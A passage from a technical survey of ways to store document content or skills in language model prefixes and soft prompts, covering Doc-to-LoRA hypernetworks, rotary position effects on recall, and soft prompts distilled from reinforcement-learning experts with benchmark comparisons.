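In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) avoid training a new prefix for each document. They instead train a second network, called a hypernetwork, to read a document and output parameters that store its content. Their main version outputs LoRA matrices, but they also tried one that outputs the keys and values of a 20-position prefix for Qwen3-4B.

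The task was to recall a four-digit number hidden in filler text. Training texts had at most 256 tokens, in up to eight chunks. In testing, the hypernetwork processed longer texts in chunks of 1,024 tokens. Recall was almost perfect up to about 8,000 tokens and then gradually declined. The question was always the same, so this tests longer texts but not new questions.

The result depended on how the hypernetwork produced the keys. Qwen3 marks a token's position by rotating its query and key. If $R_n$ is the rotation for position $n$, the score between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ is proportional to

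$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k) = q\cdot R_{n-m}k$$

Recall held up to 8,000 tokens when the hypernetwork produced $k$ and the model applied the rotation, but began to fall at around 4,000 when the hypernetwork produced the finished key $R_n k$. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the second version had to learn the rotations itself and could not extend them beyond the eight chunks used in training. Eight chunks are about 8,000 tokens in the test, so this does not fully explain why recall began to fall at half that length.

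### Prompts distilled from reinforcement-learning experts

Self-study trains a prefix to imitate a model that has a document in its context. Zhang and colleagues used a similar idea to capture a skill. They started with an expert model in a field such as mathematics, produced by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and changes all its weights. They collected the expert's correct answers and trained a soft prompt of 256 vectors to make the original, frozen model reproduce them. Unlike a cartridge, this prompt enters only at the input layer.

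They measured recovery, the share of the expert's improvement that the prompt achieved:

$$R = \frac{\text{score with prompt} - \text{original score}}{\text{expert's score} - \text{original score}}$$

Recovery was at least 90% in 22 of 23 combinations of model and subject, covering mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks. The frozen model fixed 24.9% of the bugs in one set taken from real software, the expert fixed 44.1%, and the model with the prompt fixed 45.7%.

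These figures are somewhat too high because Zhang and colleagues reported the checkpoint that scored best on the test questions. In one mathematics run, recovery peaked at 92.6% but fell to 85.7% by the end of training. In another series of runs, prompts of 2 vectors recovered 51% of the improvement, compared with 90% for 32 vectors, 93% for 256 and 88% for 512.

A prompt could achieve such high recovery even if it can only bring out existing skills, because reinforcement learning may itself mostly make a model use its existing skills more reliably. The mathematics prompt tends to make the model check its results, which fits this account.

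Zhang and colleagues also tested their four joined prompts on six benchmarks outside the four training subjects. For comparison, they merged four LoRA adapters trained on the same data, and trained all the weights of a single model to imitate the four experts.

| Benchmark | Original model | Four soft prompts | Merged LoRA | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest: refusing only unsafe requests | 80.4 | 88.2 | 85.1 | 84.2 |
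| TruthfulQA: avoiding common falsehoods | 64.6 | 64.2 | 63.8 | 61.0 |
| BFCL: calling software tools | 47.6 | 55.6 | 47.5 | 49.4 |
| TriviaQA: general knowledge | 31.5 | 33.5 | 32.7 | 31.9 |
| BBEH: hard reasoning | 11.1 | 25.8 | 23.0 | 23.9 |
| FinQA: financial calculations | 66.3 | 72.5 | 70.9 | 70.8 |
| Average | 50.3 | 56.6 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

The soft prompts scored higher than merged LoRA on all six benchmarks. The average difference was 2.8 points, or 1.7 without the benchmark for calling software tools. All the prompts came from a single seed, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Merging may also have weakened the LoRA adapters, since their updates can interfere with one another.

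LoRA did not cause the kind of damage seen on MMLU. Its largest loss was 0.8 points, on TruthfulQA, and it more than doubled the original model's score on hard reasoning. These adapters had a rank of 16, about a hundredth that of the largest LoRA in the *Cartridges* comparison, so a small change to the layers may do little harm. Several of these benchmarks also test the reasoning that the experts had learned, so they partly measure whether a new skill transfers, whereas MMLU measured whether the model kept its old knowledge.
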